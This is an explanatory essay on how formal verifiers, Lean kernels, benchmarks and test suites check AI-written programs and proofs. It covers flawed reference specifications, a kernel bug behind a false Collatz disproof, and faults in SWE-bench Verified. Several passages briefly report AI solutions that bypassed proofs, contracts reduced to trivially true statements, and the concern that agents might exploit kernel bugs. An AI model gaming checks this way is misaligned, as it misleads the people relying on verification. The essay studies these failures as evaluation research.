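One faulty reference contract was for a function that finds the smallest number in a list. It didn't require the result to be in the list, so it could accept −1,000 as the minimum of [3, 5], since −1,000 is no larger than either number. According to a comment in the file, the omission came from a translation from Dafny. All 11 accepted contracts for this task, from five models, included the requirement, and the comparison had flagged every one of them for it. After the researchers repaired the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to it. The other failed only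 because the comparison included the empty list, which the precondition excludes.

For 42.5% of the generated contracts flagged by the comparison with the reference, Verus could prove soundness but not completeness, so these contracts were at least as strong as the reference. Some may add a guarantee that the reference should have had, while others may demand something the task never required.

Other benchmarks have similar errors. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 16 of the 189 reference specifications in VERINA, a benchmark for writing verified programs in Lean. Twelve were too weak and four were incorrect. The paper also reports 18 problems among the 161 tasks in CLEVER, a similar benchmark, and most were again specifications that were too weak. VERINA's makers have acknowledged and addressed 15 of the 16. CLEVER's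 makers acknowledged all 18 but had not released corrections when the paper appeared.

Feng and colleagues judged that their system wrote incorrect or overly strict specifications for only 5 of the 188 VERINA tasks they tested it on, fewer than the number of faulty human-written references. When models are this accurate, a mismatch with the reference is no longer good evidence that the model made the mistake.

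### Ways to check a contract against the intent

Feng and colleagues found most of these faults through property-based testing, which automatically generates many inputs or outputs to search for counterexamples. For each example with a known answer, their software checks that the precondition accepts the input and that the postcondition accepts the answer. It then tries other outputs, some random and some made by slightly altering the correct answer, and checks whether the postcondition accepts any of them.

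One of their examples is a function that checks whether a list is a rotated sorted list, such as [3, 1, 2]. A draft postcondition required that if the result is "true", the list has this property, but it did not specify when the result should be "false". For the list [1, 2, 3], the search quickly finds that the postcondition accepts both "true" and "false". A program that always returned "false" would therefore satisfy the contract. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes this, as it did for GPT-4's common-elements specification.

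This kind of testing is fast. It found 13 of the faults in VERINA in nine minutes, while proving or disproving equivalence with an AI prover took about eight hours. But it has trouble with tasks that have several correct answers, because it treats any second answer as wrong. It can also miss a specification that is too strict. Three of the system's incorrect specifications passed because every example happened to satisfy their extra restrictions.

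Test results can also help a model improve a contract before submitting it. When Misu and colleagues gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex access to their test scores, it wrote adequate postconditions for 75% of methods on one benchmark, up from 60%, and 41% on another, up from 25%, as measured on tests it hadn't seen. Anthropic's Claude Code also improved, but the share of its contracts that the verifier accepted fell from 86% to 74% on the first benchmark and from 68% to 45% on the second. Stronger postconditions are harder to prove, so an evaluator who counted only accepted programs would have concluded that the feedback made Claude Code worse.

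Translating a contract back into ordinary language is a way to check it without tests or a reference. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model describes the contract in plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the description with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of an array, but the contract described the array without its last element. The first model wrote that the result contained "all elements except the last one", and the second spotted the difference.

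Hiding the request matters because a model that has seen it tends to read the expected meaning into the contract. When the researchers showed the request to the first model, the share of faulty specifications the method caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the language.

Amster and colleagues tested the method on Dafny contracts and on mathematical statements in three other formal languages. The Dafny set included 182 pairs in which the contract and the request disagreed, and all of those contracts passed verification. They also rewrote some correct contracts without changing their meaning, so that a model couldn't score well just by noticing edits. On Dafny, the method caught 94.5% of the mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the correct pairs, for an average of 93.1%. A model that was shown the request and the contract together averaged 84.0%, or 88.9% when it was also given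 a list of harmless rewrites and common errors.

The advantage may not last as models improve. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model the researchers tried as a judge, a variant of the method did no better than a single request with the same list. The contracts were also short enough to read at a glance. The method compares a contract with the written request, so it can't resolve an ambiguity in the request, such as the two readings of "remove duplicates".

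Asking the user can resolve such ambiguities. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user about those cases. For a request to find the elements shared by two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-generated programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

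TiCoder asks the user only about behavior on which its candidate programs differ, so it won't reveal a misreading they all share. Generating enough candidates also takes a lot of computation for larger programs, and the study used small benchmark tasks. Much real software changes stored data, runs several processes at once or depends on other systems. Lahiri points out that for some of it, such as a machine-learning pipeline, it isn't clear what a postcondition would mean.

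## What does a computer-checked proof establish?

Formal specifications suit mathematics better than they suit most software, because a theorem doesn't change stored data or depend on other systems. Mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language with software that checks proofs down to the basic rules of logic. Writing formal proofs used to take enormous effort. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In 2026, an Anthropic project generated a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

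### What Lean checks

Lean converts each proof into a fully explicit form, and a small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems it has already accepted. For example, if a file defines an even number as 2k for some whole number k, a proof that the square of an even number is even can use the equation (2k)² = 2 × 2k², which the kernel confirms. If someone mistakenly defines an even number as 3k, the kernel also accepts a proof that uses (3k)² = 3 × 3k². That proof is valid, but it shows only that the square of a multiple of three is a multiple of three.

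Authors can reduce this risk by taking their definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Hales counts over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems in it, from more than 700 contributors. If a definition there is wrong, other people are likely to notice when they try to prove things with it.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions that people often merge when they say that a computer has verified a proof:

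- Is the proof valid? The kernel answers this.
- Does the formal statement say what the mathematician means? Someone who knows both the subject and Lean has to read it and judge.
- Does the result matter? Mathematicians decide this over time.

Kallel and El Louadi conclude that checking whether a formal statement matches the informal question always ends in human judgement. An evaluator could automate a comparison with a second formal statement, but someone would then have to judge whether the second statement matches the informal question. An evaluator can still use a model to find likely mismatches, as in the back-translation method for program contracts, but the model can't prove that the meanings agree.

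### Four tests for AI-written Lean code

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them within 24 hours because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but those three did not. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, proposes four questions for judging Lean code. For many of the papers, nobody had yet answered all four, though Buzzard had no reason to expect any of the answers to be unfavourable.

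The first test is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, which rules out a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In Buzzard's example, a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. The statement compiles without error, and a model could correctly prove it false without disproving Fermat's Last Theorem.

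The Lean statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper. Buzzard estimates that, of the 290 theorems in the October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) looked at 38 families of results from the release and labelled 19 as having a formalized headline theorem. It based those labels on the repository's files and descriptions, and the code for at least two of the 19 covered only part of the claim.

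The same problem arose in December 2026, when OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They include the claim that infinitely many exotic four-dimensional spheres exist. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof establishes the existence of only one. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the claim that there are infinitely many depends on the written papers.

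Reading the statement can be a large task when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all, and thought the proof's existence was the best evidence that they were right. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. The proof is good evidence that no faulty definition leaves a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and have no valid proof, but a faulty definition that lets too many groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

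Next, Buzzard asks whether the code compiles. Compiling rules out missing files and proofs that Lean rejects, but large projects need powerful machines. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic provided one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Reviewers also need to check what the build includes. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents translated a verified compiler into Lean. An audit found that an early build, which appeared to cover the whole project, compiled only one file because that file didn't import any of the others. It also found 1,091 statements reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove. The researchers repaired both faults before continuing.

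The third question is whether the code proves the statement that the reader checked. A project might display the right statement in one file and prove something else in another, or add the desired result as an axiom. A tool called Comparator guards against both problems. Someone writes the statement in a separate, trusted file and leaves the proof blank, and Comparator checks that the submitted theorem has exactly the same statement and uses only permitted axioms. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) collects the main theorems and the definitions they need in one file of 170 lines. A reader can check those lines and leave the rest of the project, which is more than a hundred times longer, to the software.

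Finally, the proof itself has to be valid. The kernel normally checks this when the code compiles, but malicious code could interfere with the build, and the kernel could have a bug. Exporting the proof as plain data and checking it with several independent kernels guards against both.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows.

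Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the error in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel skipped a check for one kind of recursive definition, so it could accept an ill-formed expression. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the expression, but Kumar's code sent the definition directly to the kernel. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had since fixed. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

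A second kernel helps, provided that it is up to date and doesn't share the first one's bugs, although the episode raised doubts about how much it adds. When Paulson wrote *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), two days after the report, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura's account, published two days later, describes several. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI system to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the system found.

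*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a Lean kernel with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction if the set theory used in the proof is consistent. The proof covers the checking algorithm but not the compiler, so a compiler bug could still cause an error. A second version written in Rust, con-ron, reduces this risk. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so those two kernels aren't completely independent.

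Some people worried that AI agents would exploit kernel bugs when they couldn't find a real proof. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen an agent try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

### Short statements with unfamiliar definitions

With several good kernels available, the uncertainty is mostly about whether the formal statements match the intended claims. The clearest measurements come from an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, for which OpenAI's model formalized all ten results in Lean. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, 379 times as much as the 55.6 kilobytes of statements that people needed to audit.

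Those statements were short but hard to check, because they introduced 218 new definitions instead of using Mathlib's. A result about the closest vector problem, which is important in cryptography, had 40 of its own, including definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. The repository listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", so the published record shows no check by a human expert, although there may have been one in private. File size is a crude measure of the work involved, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge, because a single definition can take days to assess. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), expert reviewers of an AI-written formalization found that its definitions were the weakest part.

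Small differences in wording can matter too. Kallel and El Louadi give an example from the Kepler project. Hales had shown that the density of a sphere packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r. In 2017, Scharf pointed out that c could be different for each packing, whereas the intended statement required a single c for all packings. In both versions, the bound for any particular packing approaches π/√18 as r grows, because c/r shrinks to zero. But only the intended version gives a single rate of convergence for all packings.

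### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the August results led to a public argument. Alain Connes had conjectured that certain infinite groups can be recovered from their von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators built from the groups. The groups must have property (T), and every element except the identity must have infinitely many conjugates. OpenAI's model produced a family of different groups with the same algebra.

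A critique soon appeared with the claim that OpenAI's groups failed the condition on conjugates. According to its abstract, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, two separate objections had been proved in Lean. A mathematician at OpenAI rejected the critique, and other commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. Four weeks after the release, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had publicly assessed the 223-line Lean statement.

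They did report that the statement includes the condition on conjugates and defines it in the standard way. If they are right, the kernel has checked that the groups in OpenAI's proof satisfy the condition. A valid Lean proof to the contrary would have to be about different groups or use a different definition.

Later evidence also supports OpenAI's result. In *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, Zhou (2026) independently found another counterexample with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's groups are not counterexamples. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as meeting both conditions, and the reference site MathWorld treats them as settling a related question. Neither Zhou nor MathWorld audited the Lean code, so this evidence doesn't show whether every definition in it is faithful.

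### When the written proof differs from the Lean proof

A paper and its Lean code can prove the same theorem in different ways. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A model that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean's kernel accepts it. The Lean code still proves the theorem, but the kernel has not checked the argument in the paper. To grade that argument, an evaluator needs a mathematician or a model to read it, or evidence that the two proofs correspond.

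Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, even with an oracle for the halting problem. The result doesn't show that a typical theorem is hard to translate, and some important theorems have had careful formal statements for years.

### How the Lean community certified the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is one of these. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of it for Mathlib more than a year before anyone proved it. In that statement, every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even integer. Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, and the negative even integers are its known "trivial" zeros. The function is normally undefined at 1, but Lean functions must have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.

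On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of this statement in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it by going through Buzzard's four questions:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement in Mathlib.
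- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Volunteers wrote a file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
- Several kernels accepted the exported proof, including the official one, con-leche and con-ron.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the details so that others can repeat the checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof was 62 gigabytes when unpacked. Nanoda checked it in about 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three minutes. Despite its length, the proof was easier to certify than some much shorter ones because people already agreed on what it had to prove.

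### Is proof a social process?

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that long, mechanical proofs that nobody wants to read can't earn the confidence that mathematicians place in ordinary theorems. In their view, a theorem becomes reliable because people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. Their main target was the formal verification of programs, which produces proofs of this kind. Benjamin Friedman makes a related point in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes theorems verified in Lean, but considers that belief an appeal to authority until a mathematician has personally worked through the proof.

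The best reply is that trust does depend on people, but they can know a theorem is true without reading its proof if they have good reason to trust the kernel and the statement. The same kernel checks every proof, so testing it helps justify trust in all those proofs. People can write competing kernels, look for bugs and prove that a kernel is consistent, as they did after the Collatz episode. Mathlib's definitions get similar scrutiny because so many people use them.

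But they do need to read something to understand it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Within days, people working with AI had shortened the proof to about 300,000 lines and written explanations of 265 and 73 pages. The social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described had begun, but only after the theorem was certain, and it served mainly to explain the theorem.

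The reply is weaker for program verification. Thousands of people know what the Riemann hypothesis means, and many have worked with Mathlib's definitions, but a contract for one company's software may have a single author and no other readers. A mistake in that contract can go unnoticed even when there is a valid proof that the software satisfies it.

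## Can an exact checker be moved to another toolchain or take in real engineering limits?

Several kernels could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because they all read the same exported file. Program verifiers have no such shared format. To move a task from Dafny to Verus or Lean, someone has to rewrite the contract, and the model has to write a different program and a different style of proof. A score therefore depends partly on the toolchain, meaning the languages, compilers, verifiers and simulators that people use to build and check an output.

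### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested nine models on "vericoding", which means writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. Together, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model solved it. The best single model solved 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean.

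Part of the difference comes from the tools. Dafny's integers have no size limit, but ordinary Rust integers do, so a Verus proof also has to show that no calculation exceeds it. Dafny and Verus leave many small logical steps to an automatic solver, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of them. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that models learned Lean mostly from mathematics and saw few proofs about programs.

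But the tasks differ too. They came from eight sources, and a model translated many of the specifications from one language into another. When the researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. The gap between the tools also varies from source to source:

| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
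| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| Functions from the NumPy library, as Hoare triples | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| Programming exercises (APPS) | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Existing Dafny programs (DafnyBench) | 71.9% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| Arithmetic on very large numbers (BigNum) | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

The Lean contracts for HumanEval came from CLEVER, which has its own formal statements of those problems. The NumPy tasks in Lean relied on a new feature for Hoare triples, which probably explains the very low score. Without the NumPy triples, the overall rates would be about 40% for Verus and 33% for Lean, narrowing the gap from 17 percentage points to 7.

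*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by using equivalent contracts in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms and data structures. Gemini 3 Flash solved 31 of them in Dafny, 19 in Verus and 6 in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 33 in Dafny and 9 each in Verus and Lean. With ten tries at each task, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B solved slightly more in Lean (11) than in Verus (8).

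Dafny was still the easiest, but a model's Dafny score did not predict its results elsewhere well. Gemini and GPT-5.3 Codex had almost the same score in Dafny, yet Gemini solved about twice as many tasks in Verus. Gemini had up to 15 rounds of repair and GPT-5.3 Codex only 8, which may explain some of the difference.

These counts exclude solutions that a model grader rejected for bypassing the proof or using a simpler algorithm than the task requested. Lean accepted 18 of GPT-5.3 Codex's solutions, and the model grader rejected half of those. Equivalent contracts don't make the tasks equally difficult in all three languages. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a contract written to match across the languages can be unnatural in Lean.

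### Errors of logic and errors about the tool

A proof can fail because of bad reasoning about the program or unfamiliarity with what a particular verifier requires. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes. VeriFast verifies C programs using separation logic, which extends ordinary logic with a way to describe which parts of memory a function may use.

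The researchers gave three models 303 C functions, each described in three ways, and VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the 2,727 results. They then chose 50 functions that the models often failed, repaired 354 failed outputs by hand and classified the 1,652 errors they found:

- 23% were errors of syntax or type, such as a contract in the wrong place.
- 71% were "practical" errors, in which the logic was right but VeriFast needed more guidance. In one program, the minimum of an empty heap (a data structure) is defined as the largest possible integer. VeriFast rejected a correct function for merging heaps until the researchers added commands to expand that definition.
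- 6% were errors of logic. In one case, a loop set ten array elements to zero, but the model's loop invariant, a statement that must hold each time round the loop, required only that the ten elements exist.

The 354 outputs contained 102 errors of logic, so at most 102 outputs had one. At least 71% of the failures came entirely from syntax, types or missing guidance. However, the "practical" category includes 270 errors involving lemmas (supporting facts that need their own proofs), and finding the right lemma can take reasoning.

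Changes to the tool or the input can also raise the score. An optional VeriFast feature that adds some of the missing commands automatically could fix 39.4% of the errors in commands that expand or restore a definition. Adding details that VeriFast needs, such as memory allocation and integer limits, to the formal contracts raised the success rate from 29.5% to 39.9%. These rates are out of date for current agents, because the models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and they got no feedback from the verifier. But the results show why a low score with one verifier is weak evidence that a model can't reason about programs.

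### 229 solutions or 1,392?

The two studies of reactive synthesis show how hard it can be to compare scores even when the tasks come from the same competition. Their set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Egolf and colleagues | *Natural Synthesis* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Specifications | 433, all marked realizable | 1,586, including unrealizable ones |
| Reasoning setting | Medium, with at most 16,384 output tokens | Highest |
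| Output language | SMV, the model checker's own input language | Verilog |
| Time limit | 10 minutes for the model and the checker together | 10 minutes for the checker |
| Solved at first attempt | 229 (53%) | 1,392 (88%) |

The results table in *Natural Synthesis* gives GPT-5's score as 229 out of 1,586, which makes the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 look much larger than it is. The correct rates are 53% for GPT-5 and 88% for GPT-5.5, but they cover different tasks, since more than half of GPT-5.5's solutions were for unrealizable specifications.

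*Natural Synthesis* attributes its different conclusion to the unrealizable specifications, Verilog, counterexamples and larger reasoning budgets. It doesn't mention the change of model, and counterexamples can't explain a difference on the first attempt.

Each study has some evidence about individual causes. The output language can matter a lot. When Egolf and colleagues asked GPT-5 for circuits in AIGER, a lower-level format, it solved only 150 specifications, and its syntax errors rose from 51 to 145. The reasoning setting made less difference to GPT-5.5, which still solved 1,287 specifications (81%) at medium. But "medium" may not mean the same thing for both models. GPT-5 averaged 8,930 output tokens per task in SMV, while GPT-5.5 used about 6,900 reasoning tokens at its highest setting.

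Of GPT-5's 204 failures in SMV, 72 were because it ran out of tokens, 51 were syntax errors, 41 were because the model checker ran out of time, and only 40 were circuits that definitely broke their specifications. If GPT-5 had succeeded on everything except those 40, it would have solved 91%. A larger token limit, a more familiar language and more checking time could therefore account for the whole gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But most of the other 164 attempts might have failed anyway, and GPT-5.5 may simply be much better.

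To separate the causes, researchers would need to run both models on the same specifications and change one condition at a time. They would also need to test combinations, because the effect of the language may depend on the token budget. A language that takes more text to describe a circuit uses up a small budget faster.

### Proofs from real systems

Most of the tasks so far are small and self-contained. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) takes 849 tasks from eight real Rust systems that experts had verified with Verus, including an operating system, a memory allocator and storage software. Each task gives the model one function or lemma, its contract and the definitions it depends on, and the model has to write the proof. The tasks average 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in earlier Verus benchmarks.

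On *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the tasks and OpenAI's o4-mini proved 17%. The top score is far above the Verus scores in *AlgoVeri*, which uses the same verifier. In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, experts have already written the program and divided it into functions. For 460 tasks, they have also stated the lemmas that helped with the original proof. Without those lemmas, Opus 4.5's score on these tasks fell from 92% to 87%. On the hardest project it was only 41%, at an average cost of $96 per task.

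The software that runs the model also affected the results. Yang and colleagues compared a general coding agent with one they had designed for Verus. The specialised agent raised o4-mini's score from 17% to 41% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 81% to 67%, partly because it forced the stronger model to work in small steps.

Because the contracts are fixed, the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can write a specification. In a separate experiment on unfinished proofs from the operating system, Sonnet 4.5 identified five lemmas whose specifications needed changing, and human experts agreed. One lemma stated that removing the first element of a list leaves a list that doesn't contain that value, which is false for [1, 1].

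The benchmark also puts everything a proof needs into one file. In a small trial, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 two of the operating-system tasks in their original project, which has more than 150 files. The model solved one at 1.8 times the single-file cost and spent over an hour and $40 on the other without finishing. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes Dalek Bench, which is closer to this setting because a model repairs incomplete proofs inside an existing Lean project without changing the trusted specification.

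The benchmark also leaves out maintenance, since it tests each proof once and doesn't measure how easily people could understand or update it. A change to a function can break its proof, and Yang and colleagues doubt that many developers would pay tens or hundreds of dollars to verify a function again after every edit.

### Correct programs that are too slow

Contracts usually describe what a program returns but not how much time or memory it uses. The system in *AxDafny* (2026) produced verified Dafny programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. When the researchers compiled the programs to Python and ran the original tests, only 6 passed, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. The programs may have used slow algorithms, or the translation from Dafny may have produced slow Python, and these totals don't distinguish between the two.

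### From a simulated circuit to a chip

Hardware has more of these limits. A model checker can prove that the completion detector responds correctly in every clock cycle, but the specification counts cycles, not nanoseconds, and sets no limit on size or power. Later stages of design check those properties with different tools:

| Stage | What software can check | What still needs other tools or tests |
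|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Outputs for the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the circuit can be built |
| Logic synthesis | Whether the design translates into available gates and memory cells | The length and delay of the wires |
| Placement and routing | Whether the cells and wires fit in the available area | For a custom chip, the manufacturer's layout rules, which companies check with commercial tools such as Siemens's Calibre |
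| Timing analysis | Whether signals should arrive before the next clock tick | For a custom chip, final checks across temperatures and voltages with commercial tools such as Synopsys's PrimeTime |
| Power analysis | Estimated power for a given workload | Realistic workloads, detailed analysis with commercial tools, and measurements on the device |

After all these checks, engineers still have to test manufactured chips for defects and measure their speed, power and temperature, because the earlier figures come from models of the chip.

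Most benchmarks cover little of this process. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Natural Language to Silicon* that the major ones ask for Verilog and stop at simulation. Their experiment continued through synthesis, placement and routing for an FPGA, a chip that users can reconfigure after manufacture. Three models attempted 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks in each of six hardware languages, for a total of 3,636 attempts. The main target was a small FPGA with about 5,280 logic cells. The researchers also used a larger one, with about 17 times the resources, to help determine whether a design had failed because of its size.

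The completion detector would fit easily on the small chip, since it needs only 27 bits of memory and 29 of the chip's 96 external connections (one for each client, one for the output and one for the clock). A version for 100 clients would need 102 connections, so it would not fit even if it met its logical specification.

Of the 2,022 designs that passed simulation, 1,748 (86.5%) also fitted on the small FPGA, but these were only 48.1% of all attempts. Only 134 of the benchmarks' 195 reference solutions (68.7%) fitted on the small FPGA, although 180 fitted on the larger chip. Fu and colleagues explain that the models' rate was higher because they tended to write simpler circuits and because simulation had already removed many attempts at harder tasks. The models also had a chance to repair designs that failed to fit.

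The hardware language made a large difference, but the simulation scores understate it for some languages because they exclude designs that never compiled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.6% in simulation in Verilog and 85.4% in Chisel, a language for generating circuits. But it passed simulation on 177 of the 202 tasks in Verilog and only 105 in Chisel.

When the models wrote C for a tool that converts it into a circuit, only 3% to 10% of the designs passed simulation, although nearly all the C programs converted successfully. The main problem was that the circuits wait for a "start" signal and then report that they are done, while the tests were written for a different interface. The tests may therefore have rejected some correct designs. All 33 C designs that passed simulation fitted on the small chip, but only 18 passed on the much larger one, because its synthesis tools handled the generated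 Verilog differently.

Even this experiment left out important engineering limits. Fu and colleagues recorded estimated clock speeds, which averaged 162 to 174 MHz for the languages with reported figures. They didn't require a particular speed for a pass, so a design meant to run at 200 MHz could pass with an estimated maximum of 160 MHz. They reported no power figures. The designs in the two source benchmarks were also short, with a median length of under 50 lines.

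## Does passing the tests mean the software is right?

Most programmers work without a formal specification. They change large existing programs in response to requests in ordinary language, and the usual automatic check on the result is a test suite. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, grades language models the same way, and AI companies have used versions of it as a standard measure of coding ability.

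### How SWE-bench turns old bug fixes into tasks

SWE-bench takes its tasks from open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report bugs and request features there in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, which contains a patch (a set of changes to the code) and often new tests. The project's maintainers review the pull request and merge the patch into the project if they accept it.

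The benchmark's makers collected merged pull requests from 12 Python projects, keeping those that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the parts of each task:

- The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix.
- The human programmer's patch serves as the reference solution, which the model doesn't see.
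- One hidden set of tests fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved.
- Another hidden set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

A model's patch has to pass both sets, but it doesn't have to resemble the human one. Programmers wrote the new tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may use a function name that appears only in that fix and reject other correct patches. They may also cover too few cases. For example, one issue reports that Django, a web framework, accepts usernames that end in a line break. Django has two username validators, and the human patch corrected both. If the tests had checked only one, a patch that left the other broken would have passed. The grader also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the project.

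OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 it published 500 that passed review as SWE-bench Verified. These are mostly small bug fixes. The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

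By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the original fix that the task never mentioned, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description left out. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

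One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types a programmer has declared. The tests import get_annotation, a function from the human programmer's patch that the issue doesn't mention, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails before the tests start. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic. The tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

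The percentages apply to the 138 problems that o3 found hard, but 59.4% of those is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. If no model could legitimately solve any of the 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the leading model was already close to that.

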